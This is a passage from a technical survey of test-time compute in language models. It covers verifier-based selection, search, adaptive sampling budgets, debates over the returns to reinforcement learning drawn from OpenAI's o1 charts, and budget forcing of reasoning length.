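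*A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of verifier by how they are trained. Outcome verifiers learn from whether the final answer was correct, and process verifiers from whether each step was. Process verifiers can judge unfinished work, but labels for each step take more effort to collect.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) uses a simple model to simulate selecting answers with an imperfect verifier. If the verifier's score has a correlation ρ with an answer's true quality, selecting the top-scoring answer gives ρ times the gain that a perfect verifier would give. At 4,096 samples, a verifier with a correlation of 0.5 achieved 50.2% of the perfect verifier's gain. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 answers is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above, and the verifier with a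 correlation of 0.5 would get about half of each gain.

In that model, extra samples always help a little. With a real reward model, they can hurt, because its errors are not random. Some wrong answers have features that the reward model consistently overrates, and a larger pool is more likely to contain such an answer. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, in which optimising against a fixed reward model kept raising its score while true quality peaked and then fell.

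*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) derives such a peak mathematically. In its setup, a model predicts a number, and a judge prefers predictions close to its own estimate of the truth. As the number of samples k grows, the chosen prediction moves closer to the judge's estimate. If that estimate is exactly right, the squared error eventually falls as 1/k². If it is far enough off, the error falls and then rises, so there is a best finite k. Experiments on GSM8K with small language models as generators and judges showed a similar optimum.

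### Checking each step and searching

A process verifier can also direct compute while the model is still working, so the system can abandon a bad start before generating the whole solution. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, compared several ways of doing this on 500 MATH questions, using Google's PaLM 2-S* model. To train the verifier, they had the model complete solutions many times from each intermediate step and used the success rate as that step's label. They had first tried a public dataset of human step labels, but even best-of-N easily exploited the resulting verifier's errors.

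Their main search method was beam search. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, for example, the model writes 16 possible first steps, the verifier scores them, and the system keeps the best four. The model then writes four continuations of each, which brings the total back to 16, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. A weighted vote picks the final answer. A second method, lookahead search, has the model write up to k further steps before the verifier scores the current one. Snell and colleagues count this as k + 1 times the compute.

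Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind before the maximum of 256 samples. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same compute. Snell and colleagues attribute this to search exploiting the verifier's mistakes. Some high-scoring solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, while others were only one or two steps long.

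The results depended on question difficulty. On easy questions, beam search got worse with more compute. On moderately hard questions, it consistently beat best-of-N, probably because the model rarely found a correct solution without guidance. On the hardest fifth of the questions, no method made much progress.

### Wrong answers that pass the test

Software tests accept or reject answers, whereas a reward model ranks them, so one simple procedure with tests is to keep sampling until a program passes. If the tests sometimes accept wrong programs, however, no amount of inference compute can raise accuracy above a certain ceiling.

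Suppose that, on each attempt, a model has a 10% chance of writing a correct program and a 5% chance of writing a wrong one that passes. Two-thirds of the programs that pass are correct, so the procedure ends with a correct program at most 67% of the time, however many attempts it allows. No amount of inference compute spent on more attempts can therefore bring this model to the accuracy of a stronger one that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt.

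Stroebl and colleagues measured this ceiling on the HumanEval coding benchmark, with at least 200 samples per task for each model. They used the original tests as the verifier and the much larger HumanEval+ test suite to decide which programs were correct. Weaker models produced more false positives, meaning wrong programs that passed the original tests. These errors would have gone undetected if the same tests had served as both verifier and grader. Several of the weaker models would not match one attempt by GPT-4o even with an infinite budget. The pattern was similar on MBPP, a second set of programming tasks.

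The best number of attempts is even lower if a wrong answer does harm. If a correct program is worth 1, a false positive −c, and no answer 0, then a passing program that is correct with probability q is worth q − c(1 − q) on average. This is positive only if q is above c/(1 + c), which is 80% when c is 4. Programs that pass on later attempts are less likely to be correct, because the system solves easy tasks within a few attempts and the remaining tasks produce more false positives. At c = 4, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even when they ignored the cost of compute.

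That limit depends on the model and the tests. The false-positive rate rose sharply with more attempts for some models, including Llama-3.1-70B, but much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, so those families could use more attempts when errors did little harm. Most of the difference between weak and strong models came from tasks with poor tests. Better tests would raise the limit, and a proof checker that accepts only valid proofs removes it.

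### Better verifiers

For tasks without a proof checker, combining several imperfect verifiers can narrow the gap. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' method, Weaver, combines 33 reward models and language-model judges, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. It estimates their accuracy mostly from how often they agree, because two good verifiers usually agree and a nearly random one agrees with the others only about as often as expected by chance. This estimate assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent of each other, both among correct answers and among incorrect ones. Weaver also needs correct labels for about 1% of the data.

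Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested it on 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, with these results for GPQA Diamond and for the average of four benchmarks:

| Method | GPQA Diamond | Four-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority voting | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Ten reward models with equal weight | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 81.0% | 91.9% |

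Weaver reduced the average gap from 19.7 points with majority voting to 4.2. Ten leading reward models with equal weight did worse than majority voting, so adding verifiers was not enough by itself. Each additional verifier also helped Weaver less, because the verifiers tended to make the same mistakes on hard questions.

Weaver's checking takes a lot of compute because it makes more than 30 verifier calls for each answer. Weaver kept improving up to total budgets 64 to 128 times the level at which majority voting stopped improving. To make checking use less compute, the team trained a single verifier with about 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's scores. On GPQA Diamond, the small verifier kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance and added only 0.57% to the compute for generating the answers. However, it was specific to its task and was trained on 80% of the same benchmark's data.

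Results from other new verifiers vary by task. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), a learned verifier chose among 32 answers to Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. On puzzles where the 32 included both right and wrong answers, the verifier had an error rate of 3.1%, compared with 24.7% for majority voting. Countdown is a favourable case because simple arithmetic is enough to check a solution.

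A strong verifier may also do well because it can answer the question itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) gave weak and strong verifiers the same candidate answers to video reasoning questions. The better a verifier was at answering alone, the less the candidates added to its score. The gap between coverage and majority voting also did not predict how much selection would help.

If a large verifier judges a small model's answers, accuracy also depends on the compute used to train the verifier, which matters for any comparison of training and inference compute. Weaver's verifiers had up to 72 billion parameters, so its accuracy did not come from the generator's training compute and extra sampling alone.

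### Compute-optimal test-time scaling

Since the best method changes with difficulty, a system can do better by choosing a method for each question. Snell and colleagues call the best such choice the test-time compute-optimal scaling strategy. For a question q and a budget of N generations, they define it as

θ*(q, N) = argmax over θ of the probability that y = y*(q)

where θ stands for the settings of the method, such as the beam width or the number of answers to revise, y is the answer the system returns with those settings, and y*(q) is the correct answer. In words, it is the way of spending N generations that is most likely to get this particular question right.

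Nobody can calculate this directly for a new question, because it requires the correct answer. Snell and colleagues approximated it using question difficulty. They drew 2,048 samples for each question, calculated the share that were correct, and sorted the questions by that share into five equal bins. For each bin, they found the settings that worked best on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. In a second version that needed no answer key, they sorted questions by a learned verifier's average score on the same samples.

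One of the choices was between parallel samples, which are independent attempts, and revisions, in which the model sees up to four of its previous answers and tries to improve on them. Ordinary models were poor at revising, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned one on sequences of wrong answers that ended in a correct one. The fine-tuned model still turned about 38% of correct answers back into wrong ones, so the system used a verifier or a vote to choose an answer from the whole sequence.

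With the same number of answers, revisions slightly outperformed parallel samples overall. Accuracy on easy questions was highest when the whole budget went to revisions, while harder questions needed a mix of revisions and parallel samples. One possible explanation is that the first attempt at an easy question is usually close to correct, while a hard question needs a different approach, which a fresh attempt is more likely to provide.

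Choosing the mixture by difficulty matched or beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the samples, for example 64 instead of 256. The saving was similar for search with a process verifier at small budgets, where 16 samples nearly matched 64. At larger budgets, some of this advantage disappeared when the system had to predict difficulty without the answer key.

Snell and colleagues acknowledge that the fourfold saving leaves out the compute used to estimate difficulty. The estimate took 2,048 samples per question, 32 times the 64-sample budget in the example. They suggest that a practical system could use the same samples both to judge difficulty and to find the answer. Without this or a similar reduction, the procedure would use far more compute than it saves. For one family of models on one mathematics benchmark, the result shows how much a system could gain if it already knew each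 question's difficulty.

### Setting the number of samples for each question

Later methods estimate a question's difficulty from a few samples and keep those samples as candidates for the final answer. Most adjust the number of answers per question without changing the method.

The coverage formula indicates where the next sample is most useful. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an additional sample after m attempts raises the chance of getting at least one correct answer by p(1 − p)ᵐ. This gain is largest when p = 1/(m + 1). After four attempts, another sample adds 8 percentage points for a question with a 20% success rate, 1 point at a 1% rate and almost nothing at 90%. A limited budget is therefore best used on questions of middling difficulty, and it may be best to give the hardest ones no more samples.

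Nguyen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, divides the budget according to whether the model's answers agree. The model answers every question twice, then the remaining samples are split equally among the questions where the two answers differ. With four questions and a budget of 16 samples, the first round uses eight. If the answers differ on two questions, each of those gets four more samples, for a total of six. The final answer to each question is chosen by majority vote.

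At an average of four samples per question, this rule improved accuracy by 2.3 points over an equal split, across five models and five benchmarks. By 16 samples, it no longer had a significant advantage because most questions already had enough votes. The rule also cannot detect a question on which the model gives the same wrong answer twice.

An older method, Adaptive-Consistency, draws samples one at a time and stops when one answer has a clear lead. It did slightly better than Nguyen's rule on the two largest models, but the total compute it uses is hard to set in advance. Nguyen had to tune the method's stopping threshold separately for each model, benchmark and budget.

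Liu and colleagues report much larger savings from PETS, which repeatedly gives the next sample to the question where it seems most likely to settle the vote. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond, PETS needed about 13 samples per question to give the same answer as the 64-sample vote on every question, a saving of 75% over the roughly 52 needed with an equal split. When questions arrived one at a time and PETS could not compare them all first, the largest saving on GPQA was 55%.

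Those savings are for complete agreement with the larger vote. The difference in accuracy was much smaller, with PETS scoring 82.5% at the 13-sample budget and an equal split scoring 81.5%. In Nguyen's tests, PETS did worse than an equal split at four samples per question because its first round used a quarter of the budget, but it had caught up with Nguyen's rule by 16 samples.

OptScale, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Optimality for Inference-time Scaling*, sets the number of samples for best-of-N selection. The user chooses a minimum verifier score s and a desired probability α that at least one answer will reach it. If F(s) is the share of answers that score below s, the required number of samples is

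N* = log(1 − α) / log F(s), rounded up

This is the pass@k formula solved for k, with "scores at least s" in place of "is correct". For α = 90%, a question needs two samples if 20% of its answers fall below the threshold, 11 if 80% do, and 230 if 99% do. A cap on the number of samples limits the compute used on questions like the last one.

OptScale estimates the distribution of scores from the first third of the maximum number of samples, so it can save at most about two-thirds of them. One version uses only those scores, and another adds a small model trained to predict the distribution from the question. Across the benchmarks and models, Wang and colleagues report average token savings of 38%, 47% and 54% with caps of 16, 32 and 64 samples. The version with the trained predictor gave these results for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

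| Method | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens per question | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 94.8% | 22,135 | 70.0% | 79,367 |
| OptScale, up to 8 | 94.8% | 18,236 | 70.0% | 53,855 |
| Best-of-64 | 94.0% | 174,693 | 80.0% | 637,293 |
| OptScale, up to 64 | 94.6% | 76,284 | 80.0% | 343,491 |

With a cap of 64 samples, OptScale used 56% fewer tokens than best-of-64 on MATH-500. But best-of-8 scored slightly higher than either and used less than a third of OptScale's tokens. Accuracy had levelled off by eight samples, so a lower fixed limit would also have achieved most of OptScale's reduction. On AIME 2024, a harder mathematics contest, the larger budget raised accuracy by ten points, though that is only three of the benchmark's 30 questions. OptScale matched the accuracy of best-of-64 there with 46% fewer tokens.

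When a model is too weak to produce high-scoring answers, OptScale may save almost no tokens. Llama-3.1-8B on AIME 2024 scored 13.3% with both methods at a cap of 64, and OptScale reduced its tokens by only 0.03%. The token counts also exclude the 7-billion-parameter verifier, which has to read every answer. With a generator of the same size, the verifier could roughly double the compute per sample, so OptScale uses more compute than majority voting at the same token count.

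## The o1 curves and the returns to reinforcement learning

People build voting, reranking and search procedures around a model. Reinforcement learning can instead train the model to use more compute within a single answer, by writing a longer chain of thought. OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, included a chart of accuracy against both training compute and inference compute. Much of the later argument about the returns to reinforcement learning starts from that chart.

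### Two panels without numbers

A two-panel chart in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for top American high-school students, when the model gives one answer per problem. The left panel plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the right panel plots it against test-time compute, or how long the model thinks. Both compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers. In each panel, accuracy rises along a roughly straight line.

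The two panels are slices of the accuracy surface, one along training compute and one along inference compute, but OpenAI left out most of what a reader would need to place them on it. The left panel counts only reinforcement learning compute and excludes pretraining. Neither panel gives absolute compute. No point shows the effect of changing both budgets, so readers cannot tell from the chart whether a model with less reinforcement learning gains as much from extra thinking as the finished one. OpenAI also did not say how long the model thought at each point in the left panel.

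The announcement does give exact scores for the 2024 AIME. With one sample per problem, o1 averaged 74%. A vote among 64 samples raised this to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. An appendix lets readers compare o1 with GPT-4o and with o1-preview, an early version of o1:

| Model | One sample | Vote of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
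| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

A majority vote over 64 answers from o1-preview scored 18 points below a single answer from o1. Without compute figures for the three models, however, the table cannot show how much inference compute substitutes for a given amount of training compute.

### Ord's comparison of the slopes

Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), compared the slopes of the two lines. A later version of the chart, with relative numbers on the axes, confirms that each panel covers a hundredfold range of compute. Over that range, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute (30 percentage points per tenfold increase) and from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning compute (16.5 points per tenfold increase).

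The line for reinforcement learning is therefore about half as steep as the line for inference, and the same gain takes about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute. Ord estimates that a threefold increase in inference compute raises accuracy as much as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, and that a hundredfold increase in inference compute matches a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

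These figures are rounded. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, going from 20% to 80% takes 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times the compute. The difference between 4,300 and 10,000 comes from rounding a slope ratio of 1.8 up to 2. Because the ratio is an exponent, a small error in reading the chart can more than double the result.

Ord checked the estimate against a longer curve from the launch video for o3, o1's successor. On another version of AIME, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. This closely matches the slope in the o1 chart. But OpenAI (2025) reported increasing both training compute and inference-time reasoning by another order of magnitude for o3. If the later points on the curve were measured with longer chains of thought, some of the rise was due to inference compute.

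Another check compares how many tokens models need to reach the same accuracy. Ord found that o3, with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, needed about a third as many tokens to match it. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other benchmarks. The first result fits the estimate, although o3 may have differed from o1 in other ways. The second is weaker evidence, because it fits only if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not published how much it used.

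The comparison also applies only to inference compute used for longer thinking. In OpenAI's table, voting raised o1's accuracy by about 5 points and o1-preview's by about 7 for each tenfold increase in samples. o1-preview started at 45%, so the 100% ceiling cannot explain its small gain. Reinforcement learning added about 16 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is more than voting but less than longer thinking.

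### Why longer reasoning accounts for most of the gain

Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mostly by making longer chains of thought productive. He compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which can reason at different lengths, with the earlier Sonnet 3.6, which he takes to be its base model. On a chart of accuracy against tokens, Sonnet 3.6 falls only slightly below the line through Sonnet 3.7's scores, so the reasoning model was only a little better at equal length. Most of its advantage came from its ability to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. At 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens, 30 times as many tokens would add about 44 points.

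Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models. Their longer answers made each question about 30 times as expensive to answer, and whoever pays for inference bears that cost with every use.

However, dividing the credit between the two budgets is partly a matter of convention. The extra tokens were useful only because of the training, which needed them to produce most of its benefit. Training made inference compute more productive, so one fixed slope for each budget cannot describe the accuracy surface.

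A commenter on Ord's essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* objected that reinforcement learning also raises the level at which the inference curve flattens. If 100 times more inference could replace 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, xAI's Grok 4 before reinforcement learning should match the finished model when given 100 times the inference compute. The commenter doubted that it would. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning allows more inference scaling, and replied that this was the point, because developers still have to pay for the longer answers to get the benefit.

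OpenAI's programming results support the objection. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that further reinforcement learning on programming raised o1's rating on the contest site Codeforces from 1,673 to 1,807. Sampling many programs and selecting among them with a hand-designed procedure raised the rating to 2,214. An early version of o3, with more reinforcement learning and no such procedure, reached 2,724.

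On the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics problems, the specialised o1 sampled 10,000 programs for each part of a problem and scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem. o3 sampled about 1,000 programs for each whole problem and scored 396 with the same submission limit. The additional training outweighed a much larger number of samples, although OpenAI did not report how many tokens each sample used.

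Whether sampling can make up for missing reinforcement learning depends on the task. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was lower coverage at 1,024 attempts, the loss that Nguyen and colleagues studied. But on BoxNet, a task that Qwen rarely solved before training, the same training raised single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and coverage at 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

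### The step from 10,000 to a million

Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement learning compute it would take to match the jump from one numbered GPT model to the next. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each jump took about 100 times more pretraining compute, which Ord assumed is worth 1,000 times more inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so matching one jump would take 1,000², or a million, times more reinforcement learning compute.

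For the thousandfold figure, Ord cites Andy Jones's 2021 study of board games and a 2023 Epoch AI report by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. But Jones found that ten times more training was worth about 15 times more inference, so 100 times more training would be worth 15², or 225 times. Squaring that gives about 50,000. The result changes again if the slope ratio of 1.8 from the o1 chart replaces the rounded value of 2:

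| Inference increase equal to 100 times more training | Reinforcement learning needed, ratio of 2 | Reinforcement learning needed, ratio of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | about 280,000 times |
| 225 times | about 50,000 times | about 19,000 times |

The answers differ by a factor of more than 50, and all of them apply a rate measured on one kind of task to another kind. They also depend on the slopes staying constant over four to six orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning, while the longest curve Ord uses covers four. The figure of a million is therefore better read as the top of a wide range than as a measurement.

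Even the lower figures would now require a very large increase in total training compute. Early increases added little to the total because reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that share, ten times more reinforcement learning raises total training compute by about a third. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. Ord infers from a chart in xAI's launch video that Grok 4 had reached this equal split by July 2025. From there, scaling up reinforcement learning by even 19,000 times would multiply the total by nearly 10,000.

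Ord links the poor returns to how little a model learns from each attempt. In reinforcement learning, a long answer may provide only a single judgement of right or wrong, whereas in pretraining the model can learn from every token. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

In *how well does rl scale*, a commenter named Jacob pointed out that this inefficiency cannot explain the slope by itself. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute for the same progress, its curve would shift sideways on a logarithmic axis and stay just as steep. The curve flattens only if the inefficiency grows during training.

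Longer answers could have this effect. In the discussion, Ord noted that the average answer during DeepSeek's training had grown steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. If accuracy also rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against log compute is half its slope against log steps. If length instead grows as the k-th power of the number of steps, the slope against log compute is 1/(k + 1) of the slope against log steps.

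If this explanation is right, a developer could get a steeper curve by limiting answer length during training. Jacob guessed that reinforcement learning would need 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining, while Ord's figures imply three times as many. By that guess, matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute, rather than a million times more.

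### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts part of Ord's case. For tasks that a model can already solve with more thinking, Epoch agrees that adding inference compute often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. It also agrees that reinforcement learning makes harder tasks possible largely by allowing longer outputs, so a user who wants those tasks done has to pay for the extra tokens. (Epoch expects that cost to fall quickly over time.)

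It objects, however, that the 10,000-fold figure rests on slopes read from a few points on a chart with no numbers on its compute axes. Outsiders also cannot see the details of OpenAI's training that might affect the trend. The later version of the chart partly resolves this by confirming the hundredfold range of each panel, but it does not add more points, absolute amounts of compute, or information about how long the model thought during training.

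Epoch AI thinks it matters more that better algorithms can make the curve steeper. It cites a recipe from Khatri and colleagues whose curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it was still a small part of the training budget, and that the company has probably improved its methods since.

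A twofold change in slope would make the line for reinforcement learning about as steep as the line for inference. A hundredfold increase in inference would then be worth about a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning, and Ord's figure of a million would fall to about 1,000. Epoch's example shows that Ord's ratio describes particular models and training methods, and that there is no reason to expect it to hold for others. The example does not establish that OpenAI achieved a twofold change. Khatri and colleagues used far less compute than OpenAI did for o1 and o3, as Epoch acknowledges, and a curve that is steep at first may flatten early.

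### S-shaped curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to study how accuracy grows during reinforcement learning. In most of their experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 for testing. Every 100 training steps, they measured its average accuracy over 16 answers to each test problem. They fitted the results with

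R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

where C is the compute used for reinforcement learning and R₀ is the accuracy at the start. A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A separate fit describes each combination of model, training data and recipe.

With B = 2, close to a value they report for their best recipe, ScaleRL, the model makes half of the possible gain by C_mid, 80% by twice that compute, 90% by three times and 99% by ten times. Most of the improvement therefore comes within about one order of magnitude of compute, after which more reinforcement learning of the same kind adds almost nothing.

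Ord's reading of the o1 and o3 curves implies a much more gradual rise. If accuracy followed the same formula from 0% to 100% and took 10,000 times more compute to go from 20% to 80%, B would be 0.3. This value is not directly comparable to ScaleRL's, because the ScaleRL runs trained repeatedly on one fixed set of problems, while the o3 launch chart combines training data points from two different models. A developer that keeps adding new problems and improving its recipe can produce a long, gradual rise from a series of S-curves that each level off sooner.

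The main test of the formula was a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and it closely predicted the second half. They got similar results with a larger mixture-of-experts model, extrapolating from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. These forecasts are useful, but they extrapolate to only two or three times the compute used for fitting, much less than the thousandfold extrapolations in the argument about GPT-sized jumps.

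The ceiling differed between recipes. ScaleRL's ceiling was 61% on the test problems, with an error of about 2 points, estimated from three repeated runs. In one early experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other changes mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better with little compute ended up worse with a lot of it, so comparing slopes early in training can lead to choosing the wrong recipe.

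Raising the limit on answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. This fits Ord's view that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on longer reasoning. A bigger model also raised the ceiling, and the mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This comparison excludes the larger model's extra pretraining compute.

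### Training curves from 2026

More recent work shows how hard it is to tell an S-curve from a straight line during training. Cheng and colleagues fitted both shapes to two training runs of Qwen3-14B, one on mathematics alone and one on mathematics and programming. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. They then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores.

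Cheng and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model of reinforcement learning, that both formulas closely approximate the true curve over a limited range, so a good fit to either is weak evidence about the curve beyond that range. In their experiments, predictions were most reliable for mathematics, which the models had trained on, and less reliable for programming and planning. The o1 chart, which covers a hundredfold range, has the same limitation. Even if its points lie on the middle of an S-curve, as Ord assumes, they don't show where the curve levels off.

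Developers have since published longer curves, but these do not isolate reinforcement learning compute either. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows log-linear growth in single-attempt accuracy and in coverage at 16 attempts on the training problems, and steady gains on problems outside the training set. It plots these results against training steps. The compute per step changes with answer length, so a curve that is straight against steps may not be straight against FLOP. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then a penalty on thinking time led it to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and finally its answers grew longer again as its accuracy improved.

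Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports log-linear improvement over thousands of steps on AIME 2025 and a set of hard programming problems. During training, Microsoft repeatedly doubled the limit on answer length, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, and replaced the pretrained model with newer versions. After some runs failed, it restarted by fine-tuning a pretrained model on reasoning generated earlier in training. The curve therefore reflects the combined effect of reinforcement learning, the higher length limit and changes in pretraining.

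Two academic studies have begun to include model size in the scaling laws. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training compute. Chinchilla addressed the same question of how large a model to train, but for pretraining rather than reinforcement learning.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) measured reinforcement learning in FLOP and compared models with different amounts of pretraining. Models with lower pretraining loss consistently scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss predicted scores less well before reinforcement learning began, and the relationship became more regular as the amount of reinforcement learning grew. Pretraining therefore helps determine the height of the whole reinforcement learning curve,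 but the o1 chart leaves it out.

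## Longer and shorter reasoning in a single answer

One panel of OpenAI's o1 chart plots accuracy against reasoning length for a single trained model. To draw such a curve, researchers have to vary the reasoning length themselves. Models write more on hard questions, so sorting a model's answers by length would mix the effect of length with the effect of difficulty.

### Separating length from difficulty

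Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 90% right, and writes 10,000 tokens on each hard question and gets 40% right. If it had to stop at half its usual length, it might get only 85% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones right. More reasoning would then help on both kinds of question, even though a reader who compared only the long answers with the short ones might conclude that it hurts.

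Comparing several answers to the same question removes this problem, but mistakes can still make answers longer. A model that starts with the right approach finishes early, while one that makes a mistake may backtrack and try again, so a link between length and error does not show that length caused the error. Stronger evidence comes from keeping the model and questions fixed and changing the length directly, by cutting the reasoning off, extending it, or asking for more or less of it.

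The resulting curve still depends on how researchers score unfinished answers. *Budget Internalization* (2026) uses two rules. Under one, the model finishes normally, and its answer counts only if it is correct and fits within the budget. Under the other, called answer forcing, the model has to answer as soon as its reasoning reaches the limit. It then gets another 120 tokens for the answer on AIME, 16 on GPQA Diamond and 1,024 on programming problems. With a tiny budget, a model would score close to 0% on GPQA Diamond under the first rule and about 25% under the second, because it could still guess. The same model can therefore have a steeper curve under the first rule.

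### Budget forcing

In January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing, the best-known way of controlling the length of a model's reasoning. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary open model from Alibaba, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions chosen for quality, difficulty and variety, each paired with a chain of thought written by one of Google's reasoning models. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The resulting model, s1-32B, writes its reasoning, then a marker that ends the reasoning, then its answer.

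Budget forcing controls when that marker appears. To shorten the reasoning, a program inserts the marker at the chosen limit, and the model answers with whatever it has worked out so far. To lengthen it, the program blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait" instead. The model then continues reasoning, often by checking its work. The program can repeat this substitution several times.

The team's curves covered about 500 to 2,000 thinking tokens on MATH, 500 to 8,000 on the 2024 AIME and 1,000 to 4,000 on GPQA Diamond. Accuracy rose with length on all three, to 93% on MATH, 57% on AIME and 60% on GPQA Diamond. The best models now score far higher, but the experiment remains useful because the same trained model produced every point on each curve.

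Most of each curve came from cutting reasoning short, which *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes as the more predictable direction. Extending the reasoning raised the AIME score from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems, but the improvement had levelled off by the sixth added "Wait". Blocking the marker too often sent the model into repetitive loops, and its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, also limited how long the reasoning could get.

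*Continually self-improving AI* suggests varying the added word, penalising repetition or raising the temperature. It leaves open whether budget forcing would work better on a model trained with reinforcement learning. *Budget Internalization* reports a discouraging result for a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained with reinforcement learning under a limit of about 4,000 tokens. Adding "Wait" up to four times, with up to 64,000 tokens per response, made the model write more but did not restore the usual gains from longer reasoning. The training had improved accuracy within the limit at the expense of those gains. Budget forcing remains a standard baseline for newer methods, including Min-Seek, which *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) tested on two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

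Muennighoff and colleagues also compared s1-32B with majority voting by the original Qwen model, which did not catch up even with 64 votes per question. But the two models had different training, so the comparison does not show that one long answer is better than several shorter ones from the same model.

Another of their experiments shows that the effect of answer length on accuracy depends on how length is controlled. On AIME, they sampled answers from s1-32B until one came in under a length limit, which took hundreds of attempts per problem at the tightest limit. Accuracy fell as they raised the limit, although it had risen with length under budget forcing on the same model and problems. Their explanation was that the naturally short answers tended to be those in which the model had found the right approach from the start.

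### Reasoning-effort settings

Users of commercial models usually control reasoning length with an effort setting. In 2025, OpenAI's o-series models had low, medium and high settings, and users could not turn reasoning off, while Anthropic's Claude models let users turn it off or set a maximum number of thinking tokens. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in 2026, has no thinking-token budget. According to *Behold Mythos!* (2026), its reasoning is always on and adapts to the prompt, and users choose among five effort levels, from low to max.

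A hard cap stops the model after a fixed number of tokens, even in the middle of a calculation. An effort setting influences how the model works from the beginning, so at low effort it may choose a quicker method or check less. The model can still write more on a hard question than on an easy one, and "high" can mean very different lengths for different models and questions. A useful curve therefore has to plot the tokens the model actually used rather than the effort setting.

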